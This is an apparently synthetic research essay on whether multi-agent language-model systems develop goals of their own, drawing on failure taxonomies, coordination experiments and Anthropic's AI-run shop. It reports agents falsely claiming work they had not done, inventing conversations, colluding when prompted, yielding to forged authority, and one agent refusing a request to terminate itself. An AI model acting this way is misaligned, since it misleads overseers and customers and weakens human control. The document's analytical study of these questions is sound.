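# Do teams of language-model agents pursue goals of their own? Evidence from observed systems

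## What a goal of the whole system would be and how one could tell

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, works in a loop with tools. The model reads a task and writes a next step. The software around it carries out that step, for instance by running a command or sending an email, and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats the loop as the dividing line, because it lets the model try another approach when the first one fails.

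The code, prompts, memory and tools around the model make up its scaffold. Some engineers use that word only for the tools and memory, and call the software that runs the loop the harness. Much of what an agent does depends on its scaffold. For example, an instruction in a memory file can affect its behaviour weeks after somebody wrote it. One model can also run many agents at once. Each running copy has its own context, the text it works from, so it behaves as a separate agent.

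An agent team, also called a multi-agent system, is a group of agents that exchange messages or act on shared files, markets or machines. The agents don't have to talk to each other, since two agents that edit the same document affect each other's work. Some teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and assigns it to the others. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues asked a selection of companies about their practice and found that few had set out to build teams. Coding was the main exception, since commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

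### Two views of divided work

Researchers disagree about whether dividing work among agents makes unwanted long-range plans less likely or more likely.

The classic worry in AI safety concerns a single agent that holds a goal, plans in private and then acts. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues for giving these jobs to separate systems, so that no single component needs both a lasting goal and the means to pursue it. Some models would propose many plans, independent critics would compare them, and other agents would carry out small steps within a budget and a schedule, while people direct the process.

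*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes the idea to an extreme. A system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, without an error. The version it solved had 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER treated each move as a separate small task and chose it by a vote among at least three answers. The paper argues that this approach helps safety because an agent with such a narrow view is easier to contain and audit, and agents that work on each step independently are less able to collude (coordinate when they should be working separately).

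This is true only while the agents are isolated from one another. MAKER's overall strategy was in place from the start, and its agents had no reason to confer. In many teams, though, agents share files or a message board, and one agent can use either to pass a plan to another.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, take the opposite view and warn that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Their example is a termite colony. The goal of building a mound predicts the colony's behavior quite well but explains little about a single termite, which cannot build one. They answer the argument from division with the actor-critic system, a standard design in machine learning. The critic learns to predict how much reward an action will bring and is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor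 picks whatever the critic rates highly. The pair behaves like an agent that aims at reward, though neither part does, and it can plan far ahead even if the actor alone is short-sighted.

The actor-critic example shows that parts can combine into a whole with a different goal, but engineers build these systems to obtain reward, so it leaves open whether this happens unplanned. Hammond and colleagues imagine an unplanned case in which moderation bots on a social network, each told to raise engagement or filter content, together shift the users' political views. They said in February 2025 that they knew of no real example of collective agency among language-model agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that group agency may easily emerge once specialised agents have to coordinate, but this is also conjecture.

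In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson cites cases in which agents coordinated without permission and considers the earlier warnings confirmed. Anderson also argues more broadly that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. Developers still test most agents one at a time, and such tests would miss a goal that only the group has. But if the incidents have more ordinary causes, clearer instructions or a more varied mix of models may help more than searching for hidden group goals.

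### The definition and its rivals

A system-level goal is an outcome that the group as a whole steers towards, that nobody assigned to it, and that its members' separate goals do not fully explain. A group steers towards an outcome if it adjusts its actions when circumstances change, so that the outcome still comes about. A falling stone does not steer towards the floor, because it stops on a table if one is in the way.

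Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals only where doing so helps to predict behaviour, so the definition makes no claim about inner experience. Reid and colleagues similarly use "plan" to mean output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

Five other explanations can account for the same kind of group behaviour. The simplest is that the team is doing what the people running it asked for, including any steps the request requires. An agent told to publish a website, for example, is still pursuing its assigned goal when it looks for the password. Orchestrators make assigned goals a little harder to identify, because they may give a worker a task that no human wrote but that derives from one a human did write.

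Individual incentives can also combine to produce a group outcome. Several agents, each told to finish its own jobs quickly, can exhaust a shared machine even though none of them aims to. Sellers that settle on a high price may be another example, if each one profits from it separately.

Correlated behaviour occurs when many agents act alike because they run on the same or similar models, without any agreement between them. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that only the context, the scaffold and the model distinguish one agent from another. Where these match, agents tend to act alike, and a thousand of them could look like a coordinated group. In Anthropic's fiction workshops, agents in separate runs gave their first story the same title, though nobody had suggested a subject.

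People also steer these systems by prompting agents, correcting them, approving their purchases and deciding which runs continue. Anderson recounts an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers used Claude to break the operation into harmless-looking pieces for other Claude agents. The operation as a whole served the hackers' aim, which the individual pieces did not show.

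Finally, miscoordination occurs when agents fail to combine their work even though their assigned goals are compatible. It produces outcomes that nobody wanted, which an observer may mistake for the group's goal. For example, two agents that keep undoing each other's edits can seem to be defending territory when neither has noticed the other. Several of these causes may contribute to a single case.

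### Five signs

Five observable signs help to tell a system-level goal from its rivals.

1. Nobody assigned the goal. To establish this, an investigator has to read everything the agents received, from the first prompt to the scaffold's standing instructions and the orchestrator's messages. The main source is the trace, the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and, where the operator kept it, its reasoning. A habit that comes from training is nobody's instruction, but each member has it separately, so it belongs with the members' own goals.

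2. Members give up their own task for it. An agent that drops its assignment to serve the group does something its assigned goal does not explain. Anderson calls the readiness of agents to do this an important question, and reports OpenAI's belief that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to such deference. The sign can mislead, because agents tend to treat requests from other agents as authorised. One stray message may pull an agent off its task with no common aim behind it.

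3. It survives the replacement of members. If newcomers take up the aim after the founders have gone, something in the group's messages, files or roles is carrying it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, describes a successor agent that inherited a founder's work and went on to direct hundreds of others. A newcomer on the same model might have reached the same idea alone, which makes replacement by a different model the stronger test.

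4. The group changes its means when blocked. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try something like this on single agents. An agent has to build a tower of 15 blocks, the tower collapses at a preset height, and the agent can give up or start again. Starting again is a natural indication of a goal. But language models also get stuck repeating themselves, so a new route counts for more than another attempt at the old one. In a team, more than one member should take part in finding it.

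5. It predicts behaviour better than the members' separate goals do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, build a mathematical theory on this idea. They also identify a trap: any behaviour fits some goal if the goal is empty enough, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may do anything at all. An observer therefore has to name the goal in advance and state what the group would not do if it had that goal.

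By definition, a goal that someone assigned to the group is not the group's own. Of the other criteria, the most important is whether a group goal predicts behavior better than the members' individual goals do, because this tests the two explanations directly against each other. The test is harder to apply if contact with the group changes its members so that each wants what the others want, since their new goals then explain everything the group does. Anderson notes this ambiguity in the case of OpenAI's agents, where one can describe the swarm as an agent or describe individual agents that made each other worse, and the two accounts overlap. A fair comparison therefore uses the goals the members would have had on their own.

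A group may also be divided, so what looks like the team's goal may be the goal of only some of its agents. *The Crowd in the Machine* treats a self-organised group as a range of responses, because some agents joined and gave directions while others declined or challenged their peers.

### An invented example

Suppose a small firm rents a server and runs three agents on it. The log agent reports faults, the disk agent deletes old files, and the billing agent files invoices and has a card for small purchases. The owner has told none of them to keep the server running and intends to let the rental contract end on 30 June. On 1 July the server is still running because the billing agent, after some messages from the other two, has paid for another month.

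The owner can now try replacing the billing agent with one that runs on a different model and has an empty memory, or disabling the card before the next payment.

| Explanation | A different billing agent | No card |
|---|---|---|
| System-level goal: the team steers towards a running server | The other two brief the newcomer, or find another way to pay | The team finds a new route; the disk agent, say, drops its own work to copy everything to a free machine |
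| Assigned goal: a forgotten line in the shared instructions asks for constant service | The newcomer reads the line and pays too | The agents look for another permitted route, and stop once the owner deletes the line |
| Individual incentives: each agent has unfinished work on the server | The newcomer pays only if its own work needs the server | Each agent rescues its own files and lets the server go |
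| Correlated behaviour: the agents' common model has a habit of renewing whatever expires | The newcomer lacks the habit, and the contract ends | All three try the same next step at about the same time, with no division of labour |
| Human steering: an employee has been asking for renewals | The employee asks again, and the newcomer pays | Nothing happens until the employee gives a new order |
| Miscoordination: the billing agent misread an expiry notice as a request to renew | The newcomer reads the notice correctly, and the contract ends | Nobody tries anything else, and the server goes down |

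In both tests, a team following a forgotten instruction looks much like a team with a goal of its own, and the owner can tell them apart only by searching the instructions. To check whether individual incentives explain the renewals, the owner could also let all three agents finish their work and see whether the renewals continue. Observers of real systems can seldom intervene like this. They mostly have one run and whatever traces the operator kept, so they must look for replacements and blockages that happened by accident.

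### Why failure to coordinate settles little

A team that fails to reach an outcome may still have been steering towards it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that a single agent's consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. They had a language model navigate to a marked square on a grid. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the obstacles denser, although its goal stayed the same.

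Everitt and colleagues build this distinction into their measure. They take the difference between the agent's score and the score of random behaviour, and divide it by the difference between the best score the agent's abilities allow and the random score. A result of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will build a poor tower but can still get a result of 1.

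The same caution applies to behavior that looks purposeful. Arghal and colleagues placed a key on a grid that had no door, so the key was useless for the task. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. An observer who saw only those runs might have concluded that the agent wanted keys.

The gap between aim and result can be even wider for teams. Anthropic finds that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as lasting peers. If all three agents in the example tried to pay for the server at once and the provider froze the account as a precaution, the server would go down even though the traces would show three attempts to keep it running.

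## Failure taxonomies: what goes wrong in agent teams

Miscoordination is the best documented of the rival explanations, because researchers have read many traces of team runs and sorted the failures into types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies use as their starting point. The paper defines a failure as a team not achieving its intended task. Whether such a taxonomy could also reveal a goal that nobody assigned depends on how the researchers built it.

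### Building the list

Cemri and colleagues collected traces from seven open-source frameworks, which are ready-made software for running agent teams. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer or tester. In HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code. For AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the researchers built a team in which a supervisor talks to agents that each operate one app. They used AG2, a toolkit for setting up conversations between agents, mostly for mathematics. Magentic-One and OpenManus handle general tasks. The teams' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the tasks differed, so the rates can't be used to rank the frameworks.

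Six experts first read 150 traces from five of the frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of expected failures. They noted the failures they saw, merged their notes, and continued until further traces showed no new types of failure.

Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions together after each round. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for luck. If p_o is the share of labels on which two people agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

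κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters because most failure types are absent from most traces. Two people who write "absent" nearly every time might agree on 90% of labels when chance alone would give 80%, and their κ would be only 0.5. The annotators reached 0.88 in the final rounds. Since they had shaped the definitions themselves, a stricter test is a later round on two frameworks that weren't used to make the list, where κ was 0.79.

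The full dataset has 1,642 traces, too many to label by hand, so the researchers had o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, label them using the definitions and some labelled examples. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77. The 94% is misleadingly high, again because "absent" is usually the right answer. o1 missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

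### The 14 failure modes

The percentages below come from the latest version of the paper. They add up to about 100%, so each is a share of all recorded failures, not the share of runs affected.

| Category | Failure mode | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The result breaks a stated requirement |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | An agent acts outside its role |
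| | Step repetition | 15.7% | Agents redo finished steps |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | An agent falls back to an earlier state of the discussion |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Agents carry on when they should stop |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue starts again for no reason |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent guesses at missing information |
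| | Task derailment | 7.4% | Agents drift away from the task |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent does not pass on something others need |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | An agent disregards advice or results |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | An agent reasons one way and acts another |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | 6.2% | The team stops too early |
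| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody checks the result properly |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | A check passes faulty work |

The failures behind these labels are often mundane. ChatDev was asked for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and it wrote a program with a fixed word list. It did so again after the request explicitly ruled out a fixed list. An AG2 team was given a problem about ribbon that lacked the numbers needed to solve it. One agent pointed this out, but its partner kept repeating the same instruction to continue.

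In this list, misalignment between agents means poor coordination, not harmful values. In an AppWorld run, the agent for the phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username needed, the supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. In another system, two agents calculated how long a painter would need for seven remaining rooms at seven hours each. One answered 14 hours, reviewed the other agent's correct answer of 49, agreed with it, and then repeated 14 as its final answer.

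Verification can fail even in teams with an agent assigned to it. ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program because the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. In a HyperAgent run, the editing agent reported a change to the Flask web library that it had not made.

The overall shares depend heavily on which systems went into the dataset. More than a third of the traces come from AG2. Another 200 come from teams running CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, and o1 found step repetition in 196 of them. When both systems used GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports that incorrect code accounts for nearly half of the failures in two other systems and for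 none in a third.

The figures have also changed between versions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes an earlier set, in which misalignment between agents made up 36.9% of failures.

### Attempted repairs

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and AG2 while keeping the underlying model the same. The first was to rewrite the agents' prompts. For ChatDev, the new prompts let only the senior agent end a discussion and told the tester to look for unusual cases. The second was to reorganise the teams. ChatDev's agents had to repeat their work until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, or until they reached a maximum number of rounds.

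Of 32 programming tasks, ChatDev originally completed 8 (25%), rising to 11 (34.4%) with the new prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the new organisation. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, its success rate rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5% respectively. AG2 attempted 200 school mathematics problems six times each. With GPT-4, better prompts raised its accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but a team of three specialists reached 85.5%, which was not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy by between four and five points.

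Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not fix these failures and that teams need better organisation. The repairs show that organisation matters, though most ChatDev runs on the 32 tasks still failed. Model choice matters too, since MetaGPT had 39% fewer design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Newer models

All the models in the dataset date from 2023 to early 2025, so its failure rates are out of date. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 failure modes to runs with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was the most common failure with all three. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure than in the older data. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, whereas the older figures for ChatDev were 25% and 20%.

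Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two coding agents separate requests for changes to the same program. In the harder tasks, the obvious solutions conflicted, although a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that saw both requests succeeded in 62% of these tasks. Two Opus 4.8 agents, each given one request and working at the same time, unaware of each other, succeeded in 16%. Six set-ups with open models showed a similar drop.

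The researchers then read every failed Opus run by these single agents and parallel pairs. When one agent had both requests, 92% of the failures came from code that did not do what the tests required. When two agents worked in parallel, in 58% of failures on the harder tasks each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets of tests. A message channel helped only a little. The agents mostly discussed the right problem, and in the harder tasks 59% of their conversations reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

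Miscoordination can also look like rivalry. When the agents took turns, the second sometimes overwrote the first one's work, and showing it the edit history raised the rate from 15% to 30% of handovers. The second agent had never seen the request behind the earlier edits, and the transcripts suggest that it compared them with its own request and removed them as failed attempts. Its assigned goal is enough to explain the overwriting.

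### Teams as distributed systems

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures without referring to the agents' goals. A distributed system is a group of computers that share a job and exchange messages. Each computer has information about only part of the system, and engineers have long known that, as a result, the machines overwrite each other's data, act on outdated information and wait for the slowest among them.

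The researchers tested teams of one to five agents, with every agent in a team running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team wrote 20 small functions for one of three coding projects. In one condition, most of the functions were independent. In the other two, half or most of them formed a chain in which each function needed the one before. The researchers assigned the functions in advance in the first experiment and let the agents choose their own in the second.

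Amdahl's law, a classic result in computing, limits how much faster several workers can finish a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speedup, p is the share of the work that workers can do in parallel, and s is the number of workers. With five agents, the speedup is at most about 3.6 when p is 0.9 and 1.2 when p is 0.2. As the law predicts, teams with assigned work gained most on the parallel tasks and almost nothing on the serial ones.

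Teams that chose their own work were slower than teams with assigned work, with a median speedup over a single agent of 0.88 (a slowdown) against 1.36. They also failed more tests along the way (a median of 19 against 4), sent more messages, and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Their true results may be worse, because the researchers repeated runs that exceeded the time limit, 91 times in all and only for teams of this kind, and left out those that still did not finish. Free choice had the advantage of reducing the time the team spent waiting, as the theory predicts, because fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

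Some traces look like collective behaviour at first sight. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round its output to two decimal places while another planned three. They probably chose the same function because they ran on the same model and read the same task list. In another run, a Claude agent sent its teammates the same message, that it was blocked, in 13 consecutive rounds. A Gemini agent with nothing left to do offered to help and then said it would cheer its teammate on.

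In these experiments, the structure of the task and how it was divided predict the main results, so a group goal would explain little more. But the tasks were short and tightly specified, and speed, failed tests and message counts all measure progress on the assigned work.

Good results are no clearer a sign of a group goal, since extra computing alone may have produced them. On the most serial tasks, Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as one agent, but were only 1.13 times as fast. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes dividing a team's performance by the best that a single agent achieves on the same budget. A ratio above 1 would show that working together helped, but not what the team was working towards.

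### What a failure label can hide

MAST is good evidence that miscoordination was common in the teams it covers, but weak evidence that none of them had a goal of its own. The six experts began without hypotheses, so they could have noted agents that worked together towards something other than their task. They listed no such behaviour, which is a little evidence that it didn't happen. But they were looking for reasons why tasks fail, and they would have had no failure to explain if a team finished its task while also pursuing another aim. The o1 model, which labelled most of the dataset, could only choose among the 14 failure modes.

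Agents that coordinate poorly may still share a goal, because some joint plans need little coordination. For instance, each agent might follow the same note in a shared file.

If an unassigned goal caused a task to fail, annotators would label the failure by its symptom. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can have different causes. An agent may lack a fact because another agent withheld it, or because the first agent ignored the message or lost part of the conversation. Failures caused by a hidden goal would most likely be recorded as derailment, withholding, ignored input or mismatches between reasoning and action, which together make up 23% of the recorded failures.

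If members of a team derailed from different tasks toward the same outcome, a common goal would be a plausible explanation. The published examples don't appear to show this pattern. One AG2 agent correctly calculated that a man had spent $4,500 on livestock, but then gave the money he had left as its answer. Another was asked how many people a concertgoer had reported, but gave the amount by which she had overstated the number. Both agents went one step past the question asked, which seems to be a tendency of the model.

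In one HyperAgent run, the agent that searched the code thought of a possible fix but did not mention it to the planner. Withheld information like this could be concealment, but the agent's job was only to find code, and nothing in the trace suggests that another agent benefited from its silence.

Mismatches between reasoning and action are harder to dismiss as evidence of goals. This is the second most common failure mode, and the label covers everything from a slip to deliberate deception. Even a team that doesn't stop might be trying to keep itself running. In the ribbon example, though, the partner's replies are identical word for word, so a canned prompt in the scaffold is a more likely explanation.

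Researchers could reread these public traces for the five signs of a system-level goal. They are unlikely to find them, because each run covers a single task, and in a framework such as ChatDev a fixed series of phases determines which agents talk to each other.

Later taxonomies cover some of what MAST leaves out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) derives 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent held private documents and worked for a different person or organisation, its principal. The researchers judged each agent on whether it served its principal and followed the rules of the exchange. One of the failure modes is collusion. When a prompt encouraged buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every market and others consistently refused. Without such a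 prompt, none colluded. The researchers also found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so the whole group could come to believe one agent's mistake.

Their traces show that a label reveals little about motive. An agent that withholds its principal's lowest acceptable price is doing its job. In a simulated security breach, the agent in charge was following a private instruction to cover the matter up when it withheld the log entry that would have exposed the cause. Its messages alone might suggest that it was pursuing a goal of its own. In a legal task, an agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although a colleague held the report and the agent had never asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outside observer cannot tell such a false statement from a lie without the logs.

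Even this list would miss a group goal that harmed no principal and broke no rule. Reid and colleagues' glossary of failure modes does include "emergent collective agency", in which a population of agents shows goals or strategic behaviour that no single agent has, but the entry describes a possibility and isn't based on a count of traces. Tools for diagnosing failures may also miss such a goal. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), researchers mainly ask what type of failure occurred and which agent or step was responsible, but a goal that only the group has may not belong to any one agent or step. To find one, annotators would have to examine successful runs as well as failed ones, and record where each departure from the task led and which agents took part.

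## Anthropic's AI-run shop and its AI manager

Claude models run Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a start-up that also tests agents in simulated vending businesses, built the machines and the software around them. The shop ran for months with the same standing goal, whereas most of the runs behind the failure taxonomies ended after a single task. Anthropic has published some of the agents' messages to each other.

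### One agent that lost money

In the first phase, in spring 2025, a single agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

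The assigned goal was clearly to make a profit. The instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend* include the sentence "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that the business goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero.

Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others did too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

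On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. On the morning of 1 April, it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after it noticed the date and invented a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. It involved only one agent, so a long-running agent can drift far from its task without interacting with another agent.

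### Who could give orders to whom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had better tools. It also had two colleagues: Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and Clothius, which designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls.

Seymour set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in the agents' Slack channel. When Claudius wanted to treat a customer leniently, Seymour could approve or refuse. In one message, Seymour required its approval for all financial decisions and ruled out margins below 50%. According to the news site The Decoder, a diagram of the project also shows Slack links from Seymour to Clothius and to the human staff.

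Customers could ask the agents for anything but had no formal authority over them. The people running the project had final authority. They wrote the agents' prompts, and Claudius had to go through a human for every purchase because it had no access to a payment page.

### Why the manager did not enforce the profit goal

One aim of adding a manager was to stop Claudius giving so much away. At first sight it worked, since discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But while Seymour refused over 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment, it approved about eight times as many. The approval rate was therefore

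8 / (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

With 100 refusals, that means around 800 approvals.

Claudius probably made some requests without good reason, which would make the high approval rate a problem. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic counts both as revenue given up entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part of the price. On a $20 item, one full refund costs as much as four 25% discounts. Anthropic doesn't give the starting numbers, so the net effect is unknown, and the shop may have owed some of the refunds. Still, the manager reduced discounts but let Claudius give away much of that money as refunds and credits.

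Even the fall in discounts may have had little to do with Seymour. Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and prompts during the same months, and its employees grew tired of haggling. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London, but Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite having Seymour as chief executive.

Seymour's messages sounded like a manager's but provided little control. In one, Seymour praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75 and urged it to "Build the empire". Seymour also gave the gap to the quarterly target as $12,287.25, but the gap calculated from its own figures is $12,350.80.

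The manager, Seymour, also failed to catch a legal problem that Claudius missed. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic attributes these shared blind spots to Seymour and Claudius running on the same model. If a reviewer misses one bad request in five, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss only one in 25, but two copies that make identical mistakes will still miss one in five, even if one manages the other.

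Anthropic judged that procedures helped more than hierarchy, though it didn't test the changes one at a time. The new prompts made Claudius use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were realistic. It could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. These steps brought in facts from outside the conversation, which a second copy of the model could not do. Clothius was a more successful addition than Seymour, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius's job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

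### The overnight conversations

Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour had been writing to each other all night. In one exchange, Seymour declared "eternal transcendence" and celebrated earning $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes, along with an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius replied in the same style, confirming the achievement and listing the 27 notes it had written about the journey.

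Anthropic connects these exchanges with a "spiritual bliss attractor state" that it had described in the Claude 4 system card, its published report on the model's testing. An attractor is a state that a system ends up in from many different starting points. Copies of Claude that talked freely to each other tended to drift towards gratitude and mystical themes.

The drift arises partly because each agent's messages become part of the text the other responds to. If a model tends to reply a little more enthusiastically than its partner, two copies of it will grow more enthusiastic with each exchange, and neither has a different tendency that would slow the escalation.

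Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in technology companies' offices, describes this kind of escalation. Agents often used their most grandiose language with each other. For example, after a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an agent wrote that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month at no risk. The chief executive agent repeated this guess as fact and called it an "empire transformation".

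However, a model that keeps reading its own output can also escalate like this without another agent. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to handle some refunds, the chief executive agent filled its reasoning with declarations that its empire faced nuclear annihilation. It also created many useless notes and tasks.

Andon Labs saw no action that matched the talk of empire. In this deployment, which may be the one at Anthropic, a chief executive agent supervised two other agents for months, and neither tried to overrule or sidestep it. Andon Labs monitored the agents' messages, reasoning and supposedly private notes, partly with other language models. Because its real-time monitors covered only short stretches of text, it also used a reasoning model to search longer records for misconduct.

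### A shared goal or a shared habit

Claudius and Seymour drifted together from the goal people had assigned them. Their generosity is the easier part to explain. Much of what they did, from the refunds to the onion contract, is what we would expect if they were trying to please customers, and nobody had told them to put that before profit.

But Claudius had behaved the same way when it ran the shop alone, and Andon Labs calls all its agents "very sycophantic". In one example, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Each agent's own tendency to please explains the generosity, so assuming a group goal would not improve the prediction. Anthropic thinks the models made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, and suspects that this tendency comes from training them to be helpful.

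The overnight conversations are a better candidate for collective behavior, because the exchange of messages amplified them. The pair repeatedly reached the same state without instructions to do so, and one could argue that such an attractor is a simple goal. But a system can settle into an attractor without looking for a way around obstacles. Anthropic largely ended the conversations with firmer prompts, and it reports no attempt by the agents to continue them elsewhere. It also doesn't report that either agent neglected customers to keep talking, although Andon Labs found that extreme escalation made agents use their tools less efficiently.

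This looks more like a state that the conversation falls into than a goal that the pair pursues. Replacing Seymour with an agent that runs on a different model would test this further, since Claudius should try to win the newcomer over only if the pair had a goal. The result could still be unclear, because the newcomer might simply copy Claudius's tone.

Andon Labs found that an agent returned to sensible business decisions when staff or friendly customers reminded it of the profit goal and asked it to consider whether its plans were feasible. The assigned goal had apparently lost influence as other text accumulated, and the agent did not resist the reminders in favor of another goal.

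### What customers could make the agents do

People set off some of the strangest events in the shop. Anthropic held a vote to name the chief executive agent, and an employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the post to Seymour.

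The messages before the announcement show that employees had steered Claudius toward it, and that Claudius had confused naming the manager with appointing one. Someone who read only the announcement might think that the agents had chosen their own leader. Andon Labs reports a similar case in which an agent created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports. Adding the manager, Seymour, did not solve the problem and gave the reporters another agent to deceive. A reporter presented a forged board document that suspended Seymour's authority and stopped sales for profit.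 The agents accepted it and gave up the profit goal together, because they believed the board had withdrawn it.

A later agent did better against forgery. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to mislead Vendo, an agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. It also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That refusal is weak evidence of self-preservation, because Vendo was refusing many other requests and the journalist was a customer. An order from Andon Labs to shut down would have been a better test.

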